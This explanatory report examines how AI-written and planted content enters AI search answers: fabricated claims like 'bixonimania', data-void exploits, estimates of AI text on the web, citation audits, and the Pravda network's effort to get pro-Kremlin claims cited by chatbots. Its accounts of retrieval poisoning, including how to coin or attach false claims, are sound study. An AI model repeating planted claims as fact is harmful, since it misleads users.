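Google responded to Germain's findings by pointing to "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for Germain's topic shows a flat line. An AI search service has to answer from the pages it finds, and if there is only one, no other source can outrank or contradict it. In Yu and colleagues' laboratory test, by contrast, misleading pages competed with ten ordinary ones, and the answering model hardly ever cited the misleading ones.

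A failed attempt to copy the hot-dog story shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article saying she had won a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim by then appeared in several places, including the BBC article in which he repeated it to explain that it was false.

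A false answer does little damage if nobody asks for it, so Google's point about scale has force, but someone who plants a claim can also prompt people to ask about it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested two ways of doing this. In one, the attacker coins a term, defines it on a web page and then spreads it so that people look it up. In the other, the attacker attaches an invented claim to a real event, for instance by telling people interested in the Singapore Airshow that small aircraft are always red. Their questions then combine a well-covered event with a claim that only the attacker has written about.

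New events create similar gaps without anyone planning them. On the day of an announcement or an accident, few pages cover it, and an automated site can publish before a reporter has checked anything. While a real Google update was still under way in March 2026, Ray found AI-generated articles that claimed to list its winners and losers but named no sites.

### Bixonimania

The best-known invented claim is "bixonimania", a condition of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students how material on the web gets into language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, research papers that no reviewer has checked, beginning in early 2024.

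The team made the fraud easy to spot. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and that the text said the whole paper was made up. Even so, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

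Some of those replies answered questions that named the disease, which was the easy case because no other source existed. Others responded to descriptions of symptoms. In those, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and mentioned bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around training data, but replies that appeared within months of the first posts probably relied on live search, because a new model usually takes longer to train and release.

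The disease then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, cited one of the preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal, Cureus, withdrew the paper in March 2026 because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease (*Retraction*, 2026). The three researchers disagree with the decision, according to the notice.

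Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, since a journal is a stronger source than a blog, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after the paper appeared. Developers had also released newer models by then, which might have answered differently even without the citation.

### Whether any test completed a full turn

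None of these tests established all four links. Bixonimania seems to come close because chatbots repeated an invented claim that later turned up in a journal, but nobody has shown that the two events are connected. The researchers may have got the reference from an AI tool, or they may have found the preprint themselves and not read it closely. AI output returned to the public record in this case only if an AI tool supplied the reference or the passage.

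Ray's false update came closer to completing the loop. An AI system wrote the article, Google's system found it and relied on it, and other websites then carried the story. Ray deleted the article after people told her they had seen it in news feeds and on sites that copy content automatically. She does not show who or what wrote those copies. They would complete the loop if a program had used a language model to rewrite the article, but word-for-word copies would add no new AI text.

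The story also returned to the public web through a forum post. In a discussion on WebmasterWorld (2026), a forum for website owners, a publisher described the detailed account Google's AI had given of the January update and asked what an average publisher was expected to believe. Ray replied on 26 January that there had been no update. A person had to post the AI's claim for it to reach this public page, where the correction also appears.

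Ray describes another false update that nobody planted as a test. In 2025 she got an answer from Perplexity that described a September "Perspective" update and cited two agency blogs, which she judged to be AI-written. Her theory is that one AI article invented the update, and automated sites then rewrote that article and each other's versions until the update had many apparent sources. Months later, chatbot answers still described it as real. If the theory is right, the claim went around the feedback loop several times. But there is no known first page or record of who copied whom, so the same pattern could have come from a few marketers using chatbots to write about a rumour.

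To settle such questions, a researcher could plant a claim with markers, search for those markers on other people's pages, find out how those pages came to be written, and then delete the originals to see whether the claim survived. Liu and colleagues did part of this. They watched for derivative posts but published no count, and they deleted their 27 articles on day 11. Doubao kept citing the articles about the protocol until the measurements ended on day 15, which suggests that it was using stored copies of the old pages rather than new pages based on them.

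### After exposure

Publicity usually changed the answers, but did not always improve them. An anonymous reader commented under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) that by 25 February 2026 Grok was describing Germain's article as deliberately fake. The same answer still began by calling Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion".

In an earlier case, an AI system's output did return to the record and shape a later AI answer. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza, and journalists wrote widely about the mistake. Fortune (2024) reported that Google was still giving the answer afterwards when people asked how much glue to use, now citing a Business Insider article about the mistake. The output returned through the reports of journalists who found the mistake worth writing about, so this was not a full turn of the loop.

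Chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the television programme. The blogger aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which has become the main source on the subject, rather than to models getting better at detecting deception. The day after the broadcast, a video creator on the Chinese site Bilibili successfully repeated the trick with a different invented product.

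## Measurements of how much of the web AI writes and reads

Planted claims show that one page can get into an AI answer, but not how much AI text is on the web for AI systems to find or how much of the web those systems read. The broadest estimate of AI writing, by Visokay and colleagues, is that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

### A sample of five million pages

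Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating from January 2019 to August 2026. Common Crawl is a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month, and many AI developers use it for training.

The researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked domains link to a domain, because a simple random sample would have included very few pages from the web's most important sites. They sampled up to 20,000 domains from each snapshot, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and then chose pages at random within each domain. They weighted the results to match the archive's mix of tiers, languages, page lengths and domain types. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text because detectors do badly on short passages.

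The estimated AI share was near zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

By August 2026, AI text appeared on 32.8% of pages written only in English and 17.0% of pages with no English. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages, and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Most of these gaps remained when the researchers compared pages with the same mix of other characteristics. The non-English figure is the least certain because it relies on a single detector that misses most AI text in languages other than English.

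### How detectors work and how they fail

Visokay and colleagues used two kinds of detector. Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which needs no such examples, measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, relative to how hard a second model's predictions for the same text would be. A low score suggests AI writing.

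Both kinds of detector sometimes label human text as AI-written and sometimes miss AI text. The Binoculars-based system in *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified a site hosting the Bible as AI-written, because language models have memorised the Bible and predict it easily. Heavily edited text causes the opposite error. In a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%.

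If a detector's error rates are known, a simple formula converts the share of pages it flags into an estimate of the true share:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of all pages. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages and catches 72% of AI-written pages, the estimated AI share is 23%. If it catches only 50% of AI-written pages, the estimate rises to 34%.

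To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, although the researchers had set it to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. They estimated detection rates from collections of known AI text, where Open Pangram caught 72% of the texts in the main English collection but only 36% of those in other languages.

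The full statistical model estimates the error rates and the AI share together, and allows the error rates to change once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of it put the AI share for August 2026 between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot where the false-positive rate could keep changing, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the AI share declined towards the end. The data do not show which model is right, because a rise in flagged pages could come from more AI text or from more human text being misclassified. The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow.

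The second detector, Binoculars, does little to settle whether the rise is real, because it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a separate study of English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. As a check, they ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector that had flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. Pew reports that this detector also showed a steady increase.

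Averaging over many pages reduces the effect of a detector's errors. A study by He and colleagues classified whole websites as mostly AI-written or not. With one page per site, their system missed about 15% of the AI-written sites in their tests. With 15 pages, it missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. Judgments about a single text can't be averaged in this way. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding.

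### Why published figures range from 10% to 74%

Two higher figures come from marketing companies. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports a count by Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, including the detector it used. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, reports that AI writes about half of online articles. These counts differ in which pages they include and how much AI text a page needs to qualify.

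| Source | Pages or sites included | What qualifies as AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New English pages, one per domain | Any AI text | April 2025 | 74% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 35% |
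| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | AI-generated or AI-edited | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language | AI-generated or AI-edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and colleagues | English-language sites with enough prose | Mostly AI sites | Early to mid-2026 | 21% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | Significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |

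The 74% figure includes every page with any detected AI text, however little. Only 2.5% of the pages in the Ahrefs study were entirely AI-written. Together with pages that were more than 70% AI text, they made up between 14% and 18% of the sample, depending on how one reads Law's breakdown. Law gives no error rates for the detector, and even a small tendency to flag human sentences would greatly inflate a count of pages with any AI text.

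Graphite's figure of half comes from a sample of 55,400 pages, which included only articles and lists with a publication date and the hidden code that publishers add to help search engines recognise articles. That excludes much of the web, such as shop pages and most company home pages. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, the detectors also missed 2% or less of a set of AI-written test articles, but Graphite had generated those with plain instructions and did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

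The age of the pages explains much of the gap between 35% and 10% in the Pew study. However, only 10 to 15% of pages had a publication date, and those pages may differ from the rest.

The gap between the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found on English pages and the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found is harder to explain, because both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues excluded short pages. They calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of pages if they included every English page. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Stricter detector settings at Pew may explain the rest. Pew's version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and the team didn't correct for AI text the detector missed.

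The two studies also appear to conflict on the trend. Graphite's AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the AI share of all pages in the larger study has risen faster than before. A steady AI share of new pages would raise the share of all pages more and more slowly. If both results are right, something else must explain the faster rise, such as AI text spreading to other kinds of page or site owners replacing old pages more quickly.

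Some parts of the public record contain less AI text than new web articles do. *SnapJudge* (2026) ran its detector on mathematical proofs in papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. The detector flagged 17.6% of proofs from August 2026 but only 0.008% of those from years before ChatGPT, so few of the August 2026 flags are likely to be false alarms. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues that found signs of AI in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers.

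### Labels and watermarks

Labels and watermarks could in principle replace guesswork based on style. A label is a publisher's statement that AI wrote a text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words so that software with the right key can recognise it. None of the counts in the table used either.

Labels depend on publishers using them, and according to the newspaper audit's title, they rarely disclose AI use. Dolezal and colleagues describe text watermarks as easily circumvented, although they cite other work for this and did not test it. The retrieval loop can also remove watermarks when nobody is trying to hide anything. An AI search service rewrites what it reads, which can destroy the pattern of words that forms the watermark. The answer would then have no watermark unless the answering model added its own.

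Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human work instead, with cryptographic records of where a text came from. These records would help a search service find sources that people had vouched for. But most human writing already online has no such record, so a missing record would not show that AI wrote a text.

### Less AI text at the centre of the web

A feedback loop that runs through search depends on where the AI text is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes the sites of Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the least central tier. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for about 79% of the growth since 2021. The pattern barely changes when the tiers have the same mix of languages, domain types and page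 lengths.

PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each domain. Combining each tier's figure with its average weight in the link network suggests that this person would find AI text on roughly 16 to 21% of pages, compared with 24% if they picked pages at random.

Ranking by links could therefore offset some of the amplification that Yu and colleagues found in the laboratory, where neither ranker used links. It could also lower the reproduction number, because AI systems would find fewer AI-generated pages.

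Studies of search results partly support this. He and colleagues put 10,000 how-to questions to Microsoft's Bing in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites it returned as mostly AI-written, compared with 20.9% of Common Crawl sites in 2026. Part of that gap may exist because the Common Crawl sample is later, since the share there had been rising for years. About two thirds of the questions had at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20 results, but that would happen even if only 5% of results were mostly AI-written, provided they were spread randomly across the questions.

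*AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* (Alleyne, 2025) reports another Graphite study, which found that people had written 86% of the top-ranking pages on Google. The human share of new articles is lower, at 50%, but search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. The result again depends on what counts as AI content. EMARKETER's *Google doesn’t penalize AI content* reports that Ahrefs found at least some AI text on 86.5% of top-ranking pages.

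Links give weaker protection on sites where anyone can post. Visokay and colleagues assign every page the rank of its domain, so an AI-written post on a popular platform immediately counts as central. Liu and colleagues found that AI search often cites such platforms, and their planted posts did much better there than on a new blog. AI text on a few open platforms could therefore have a much higher reproduction number than the web average. Common Crawl also misses many large social media sites, so this study can't measure how much AI text they carry.

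### Automated visits to websites

The best-known figure on machine reading comes from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites. Its network serves about a fifth of the web, according to The Dallas Express' *Bots Surpass Human Traffic Online, Cloudflare CEO Says*. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the bots' share at 57.5% of requests for web pages.

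A request is a message that a browser or other program sends to a website to get a file. Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that contain a page's text and layout. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the figure leaves out video streaming and mobile apps. Someone who spends an hour reading a long article may make only one such request, while a program that checks a thousand prices makes a thousand.

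Most of these bots are probably not AI systems. In 2025, AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests. Non-AI bots alone already made more requests than people at the start of that year, so June 2026 was probably not the first time that bots overtook people. The AI share has probably grown since 2025. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) reports that AI crawlers made up 20.3% of verified bot traffic in May 2026. If that share held for all bots, which is uncertain, AI crawlers would account for about 12% of page requests.

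Other companies count differently. Osmonbekov reports that Thales, a French security company, put bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 but said bot traffic had overtaken human traffic in 2023. No company sees the whole web. Detection systems mainly catch bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, so an agent that operates an ordinary browser can pass for a person.

The fastest growth is among agents that click links and fill in forms. Their traffic grew about 80-fold (7,851%) in a year, from a very low starting point, according to the security company HUMAN Security. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises the same report, says that agents remained a tiny percentage of traffic in 2025. Over 95% of AI-driven traffic involved shopping, streaming and media, or travel, so many agents may have been comparing prices or booking trips rather than gathering evidence for their own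 writing.

About two thirds of the AI-driven traffic came from crawlers collecting training data. A page they copy may never reach a model, because developers filter the collected pages and remove duplicates. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* separates these crawlers from search crawlers and from bots that fetch pages for a user's task. Only fetches for a user's task are close to an AI system consulting a source, and the system may still ignore what it finds.

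Request counts can also underestimate how much machines read. A search service can copy a page once and use that copy in thousands of answers without visiting the site again. Doubao appeared to do this when it kept citing articles that Liu and colleagues had deleted.

These traffic counts show that machines read the web on a large scale, but not who wrote the pages they request. The search studies show that search engines return some AI-written pages. Neither measures how often an AI system finds AI text, which requires checking the sources behind its answers.

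### Rising numbers without a self-sustaining loop

Law draws a stronger conclusion from the 74%, predicting that AI content "will spread at an ever faster rate" because new pages will draw on older AI pages. This describes a loop with a reproduction number above 1, but the evidence is a count from a single month, which cannot show what any of the pages drew on.

The faster rise that Visokay and colleagues found since 2025 would fit such a loop, but it would also fit more people ordering text from cheaper and better tools. Several details suggest the second explanation. Most of the growth is on poorly connected sites, which AI search is less likely to find and build on. He and colleagues found that mostly AI-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites and that many share an owner. Commercial site builders can turn a short description into a whole website, so one person's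 decision can add dozens of pages. In the minimal model, all of these pages count as orders, which can lower the human share without any loop.

The plateau in AI's share of new articles is also hard to reconcile with runaway growth. If AI articles led to more AI articles without anyone requesting them, their share should have kept rising unless human output grew just as fast. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI because the articles did poorly in search. If so, a ranking change that favoured AI articles could restart the rise by giving people a reason to order more.

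A web archive cannot settle the question because it stores the finished page and the date of the copy, but not the instructions given to the AI system or the earlier AI texts that the system used.

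## Audits of the sources that AI search engines cite

Researchers audit AI search services by giving them a fixed list of questions, collecting the pages that the answers cite and classifying each page. These audits test the middle steps of the feedback loop on real products, showing whether AI systems find AI-generated text and, less directly, whether they rely on it.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) divided 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% appeared in none of the cited pages, and about 4% contradicted a cited page or concerned a point on which the pages disagreed. Answers therefore mostly match their sources, but this doesn't show that they rely on them, because the model might have made some of the same claims without reading the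 pages.

According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to an AI Overview.

### How much of the cited material is AI text

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 English-language questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 432 questions about politics and health came from a collection of real queries to AI search services, and the 280 about the environment came from users of a climate chatbot. The researchers entered every question through the services' ordinary websites, because a service can answer differently through its developer interface.

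The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154. Many of the rest were PDFs, videos or images, or were no longer accessible. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed about 16% of the extracted texts as AI-generated.

That figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 newly generated AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same fraction of the AI-written pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, in which case that estimate is too high. The researchers searched 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped to write them, and found none.

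Copilot cited the most AI text, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with the overall 16%. The counts show that Allaham and Diakopoulos divided by roughly all the pages each service cited, including those they could not read. For example, ChatGPT's 765 AI pages are 7.3% of the 10,453 pages it cited. The rates would be higher as shares of the readable pages. The same applies to the rates by topic, which were 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics.

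Most of the AI text came from sites that the services rarely cited. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI pages. Two thirds of the domains with any AI text had just one AI page. This fits Visokay and colleagues' finding that central sites across the web have less AI text. The pattern may also help explain Copilot's high rate, since Copilot spread its citations more evenly across domains than the other three services.

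Some well-known sites also supplied AI text, including Reddit, the *Times of India* and PubMed Central, a government archive of research papers. The site with the eighth-highest number of AI pages was factually.co, described on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool". If its pages are answers that its own system wrote from web sources, AI search services are citing another AI search service's output. That would be three consecutive steps of the feedback loop, and the loop would be complete if the new answers also went online.

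### Google's AI Overviews and the control for search rank

An AI search service might cite AI text often because it favors such text, or because ordinary search already ranks that text highly. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, which studied Google's AI Overviews for queries on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm.

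Google's AI Overviews are more likely to cite pages near the top of the search results. If AI-generated pages ranked higher on average, AI Overviews would cite them more often for that reason alone. Kakimov and colleagues therefore took rank into account when they compared AI and human documents. The AI documents still received more citations, and the gap was widest near the top of the results.

However, most of the difference came from citations to pages that were not in the search results. These pages have no rank, so researchers cannot control for it. They also have no comparison group, because researchers can see the outside pages that Google cited but not the ones it considered and did not cite.

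Suppose the search results contain 900 human pages and 100 AI pages, and Google's AI Overviews cite 10% of each. They also cite 80 human pages and 20 AI pages from outside the results. If a researcher includes these extra pages in both the number cited and the total, the citation rate is 17% for human pages (170 of 980) and 25% for AI pages (30 of 120), even though Google cited human and AI pages in the results at the same rate.

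Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, which seems to describe the same data, covers 29,000 queries. It found that 10.4% of citations went to AI-generated text and 52% went to pages outside Google's top 100 results. The AI-generated share was 12.8% among citations to pages outside the top 100 and 7.7% among citations to pages within it.

One likely reason for the outside citations is query fan-out, in which Google splits a question into several related searches. Ahrefs suggests that Google then cites the pages that appear most often across those searches, Search Engine Journal reports. A page that does not rank for the original question could rank first for a related one. Content farms often write for narrow questions, so fan-out might bring in more of their pages. The apparent preference for AI text would then be an effect of rank in searches that the researchers did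 not see.

Jonathan Gillham, one of the research's four authors, also founded Originality.ai, which sells AI-text detection and published Lambert's article. The company's detector classified the pages in that article. Detector errors could create a gap between AI and human pages if the detector tended to flag clear, well-organised human writing as AI and Google tended to cite such writing. Errors that were equally common in cited and uncited pages would not create a gap.

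Google has objected to a different audit, which tested whether AI Overviews were accurate rather than whether their sources were AI-written. A Google spokesperson said that study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The Decoder describes two weaknesses that also affect source audits. The study used an AI model, which can make mistakes, to check the answers, and identical searches seconds apart can produce different AI Overviews.

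### The right comparison for amplification

An AI share of 16% among cited sources is evidence that AI search amplifies AI text only if the AI share of the available pages is lower.

Published estimates of that share lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI search cites AI text more often than a random choice of pages would. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages, which would mean that AI search cites it about half as often as a random choice would. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found significant signs of AI on 10% of English pages, which would mean 1.6 times as often. Neither study used the same method as the citation audit.

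Both also cover the wrong set of pages, because a service answering a question about drug interactions chooses among pages about medicines, not all the shops, company sites and blogs on the web. A cited share of 16% would mean that the service strongly favours human sources if half the pages on a narrow health topic are AI text, but that it amplifies AI text about threefold if only 5% are. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not measure the share of AI text among the pages available on each topic. Yu and colleagues could calculate amplification because they built the pool of documents themselves.

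Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports that roughly nine in ten of the cited pages contained at least some AI text, and compares this with 74% of the new pages in Law's study for the same company. Ahrefs suggests that AI Overviews may be biased towards AI text, but acknowledges that many of the cited pages are not new.

AI Overviews draw heavily on pages that rank highly in Google, so those pages are a better comparison than new ones. Ahrefs found some AI text on 86.5% of them, almost the same share as among cited pages. Most of the gap between new pages and cited pages may therefore already exist in ordinary search results. Ahrefs also found almost no relation between how much AI text a page contained and how early the AI Overview cited it.

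Lambert's 7.7% has no such comparison, because the article does not give the AI share of all the top 100 results. Kakimov and colleagues used a stronger design, which includes ranked pages that Google did not cite. Among ranked pages, it provides the best evidence so far that a deployed service amplifies AI text. To extend the comparison to cited pages outside the ranking, a researcher would also need to collect the results of the related searches and run every page through the same detector.

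### Whether AI search cites credible sites

Whether AI wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is credible, so a service could cite more AI text while also choosing more reputable sites. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) explains that Google has long applied strict criteria to health information in its ordinary search results, ranking academic and government sites above commercial ones. If AI Overviews choose sources differently, those criteria may protect readers less.

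Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews with the links on the first page of results for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a credibility score that combines expert and public ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1, where Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and first-page links averaged 0.61.

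Much of that advantage comes from social media, since half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the AI Overview citations. When the researchers counted only the top result for each query, ordinary search scored higher than AI Overviews, at 0.78 against 0.74. It also scored slightly higher over the top three results. Someone who reads only the first few results would therefore see sites at least as credible as those an AI Overview cites.

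About 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results. Their average credibility was slightly higher than that of the cited domains that did, so citing a domain from outside the first page is not generally a sign of poor sourcing. But credibility scores exist for only 60% of AI Overview citations, and they cover established news sites better than small or new ones. Most AI text appears on small sites, so this finding can't contradict Kakimov and colleagues' result about AI-written documents.

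Grossman, Smith and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The top source was one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. Both AI services were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites.

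For questions about American politicians, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Gemini also cited Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, more often.

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that ordinary search puts more established sites at the very top and that AI Overviews spread their citations more widely. In the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, the 100 most common sites received 57% of AI Overview citations but 72% of first-page links. If AI search gives less-known sites more prominence, it weakens the protection that ranking by links offers against AI text.

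Publishers that block AI crawlers also keep human reporting out of some AI answers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *The New York Times*, all of which block the crawler Google uses for its AI products. Ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned those publishers for at least 20 queries.

By contrast, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports more recent data in which government health sites, research sites and regulators rose among the sites that ChatGPT cites most in the United States, while sites that explain a subject second-hand fell. The human share of cited texts may rise if this shift extends to all of ChatGPT's citations. A ranking of the most-cited sites can't show whether it does, because 97% of the AI pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit came from outside the 25 most-cited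 domains.

Southern also reports that ChatGPT gave most of its answers to logged-out free users without searching the web, so AI text can affect those answers only through training.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. Some have names such as Trump.News-Pravda.com, and about 40 are in Russian and refer to regions of Ukraine. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network collects articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. Audits of the network therefore test whether mass publication can get claims into AI answers, not whether AI systems favour AI text.

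The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, asking about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malicious way. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers. Seven of the ten cited articles from the network, according to UNITED24 Media.

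Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and had counted toward the figure some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

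The pattern of citations across questions supports the study's alternative explanation, data voids. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked. All 34 citations of the Pravda network came in answers to the first ten questions, for which few other sources existed. None of the 96 answers about the well-known claims cited the network.

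Almost all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the result may reflect that product more than chatbots in general. The test also can't rule out that Pravda content influenced the chatbots' answers through training, which might leave no citation.

The two explanations also overlap, because someone can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes how false stories end up in the search results that AI systems summarise when fringe sites repeat them widely enough. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website posing as an American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, apparently to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. A researcher at the Quincy Institute found that an advertising firm had built the site, and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These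 reports count as orders in the minimal model.

### Why later audits found such different rates

Later tests of pro-Kremlin claims have not settled on one figure, partly because they asked about different things.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Share that repeated or supported a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 450 | 33% |
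| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Obscure and well-known false claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The Demos figures come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. Demos, a British think tank, studied claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that the late Yevgeny Prigozhin set up. One in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and just over half refuted them.

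The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The Index chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered, such as the supposed Russian capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that questioned the claim. Among the answers repeating a claim, 48% of Mistral's and 28% of Claude's stated it as true. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave answers that ranged from treating the capture as fact to reporting no evidence for it.

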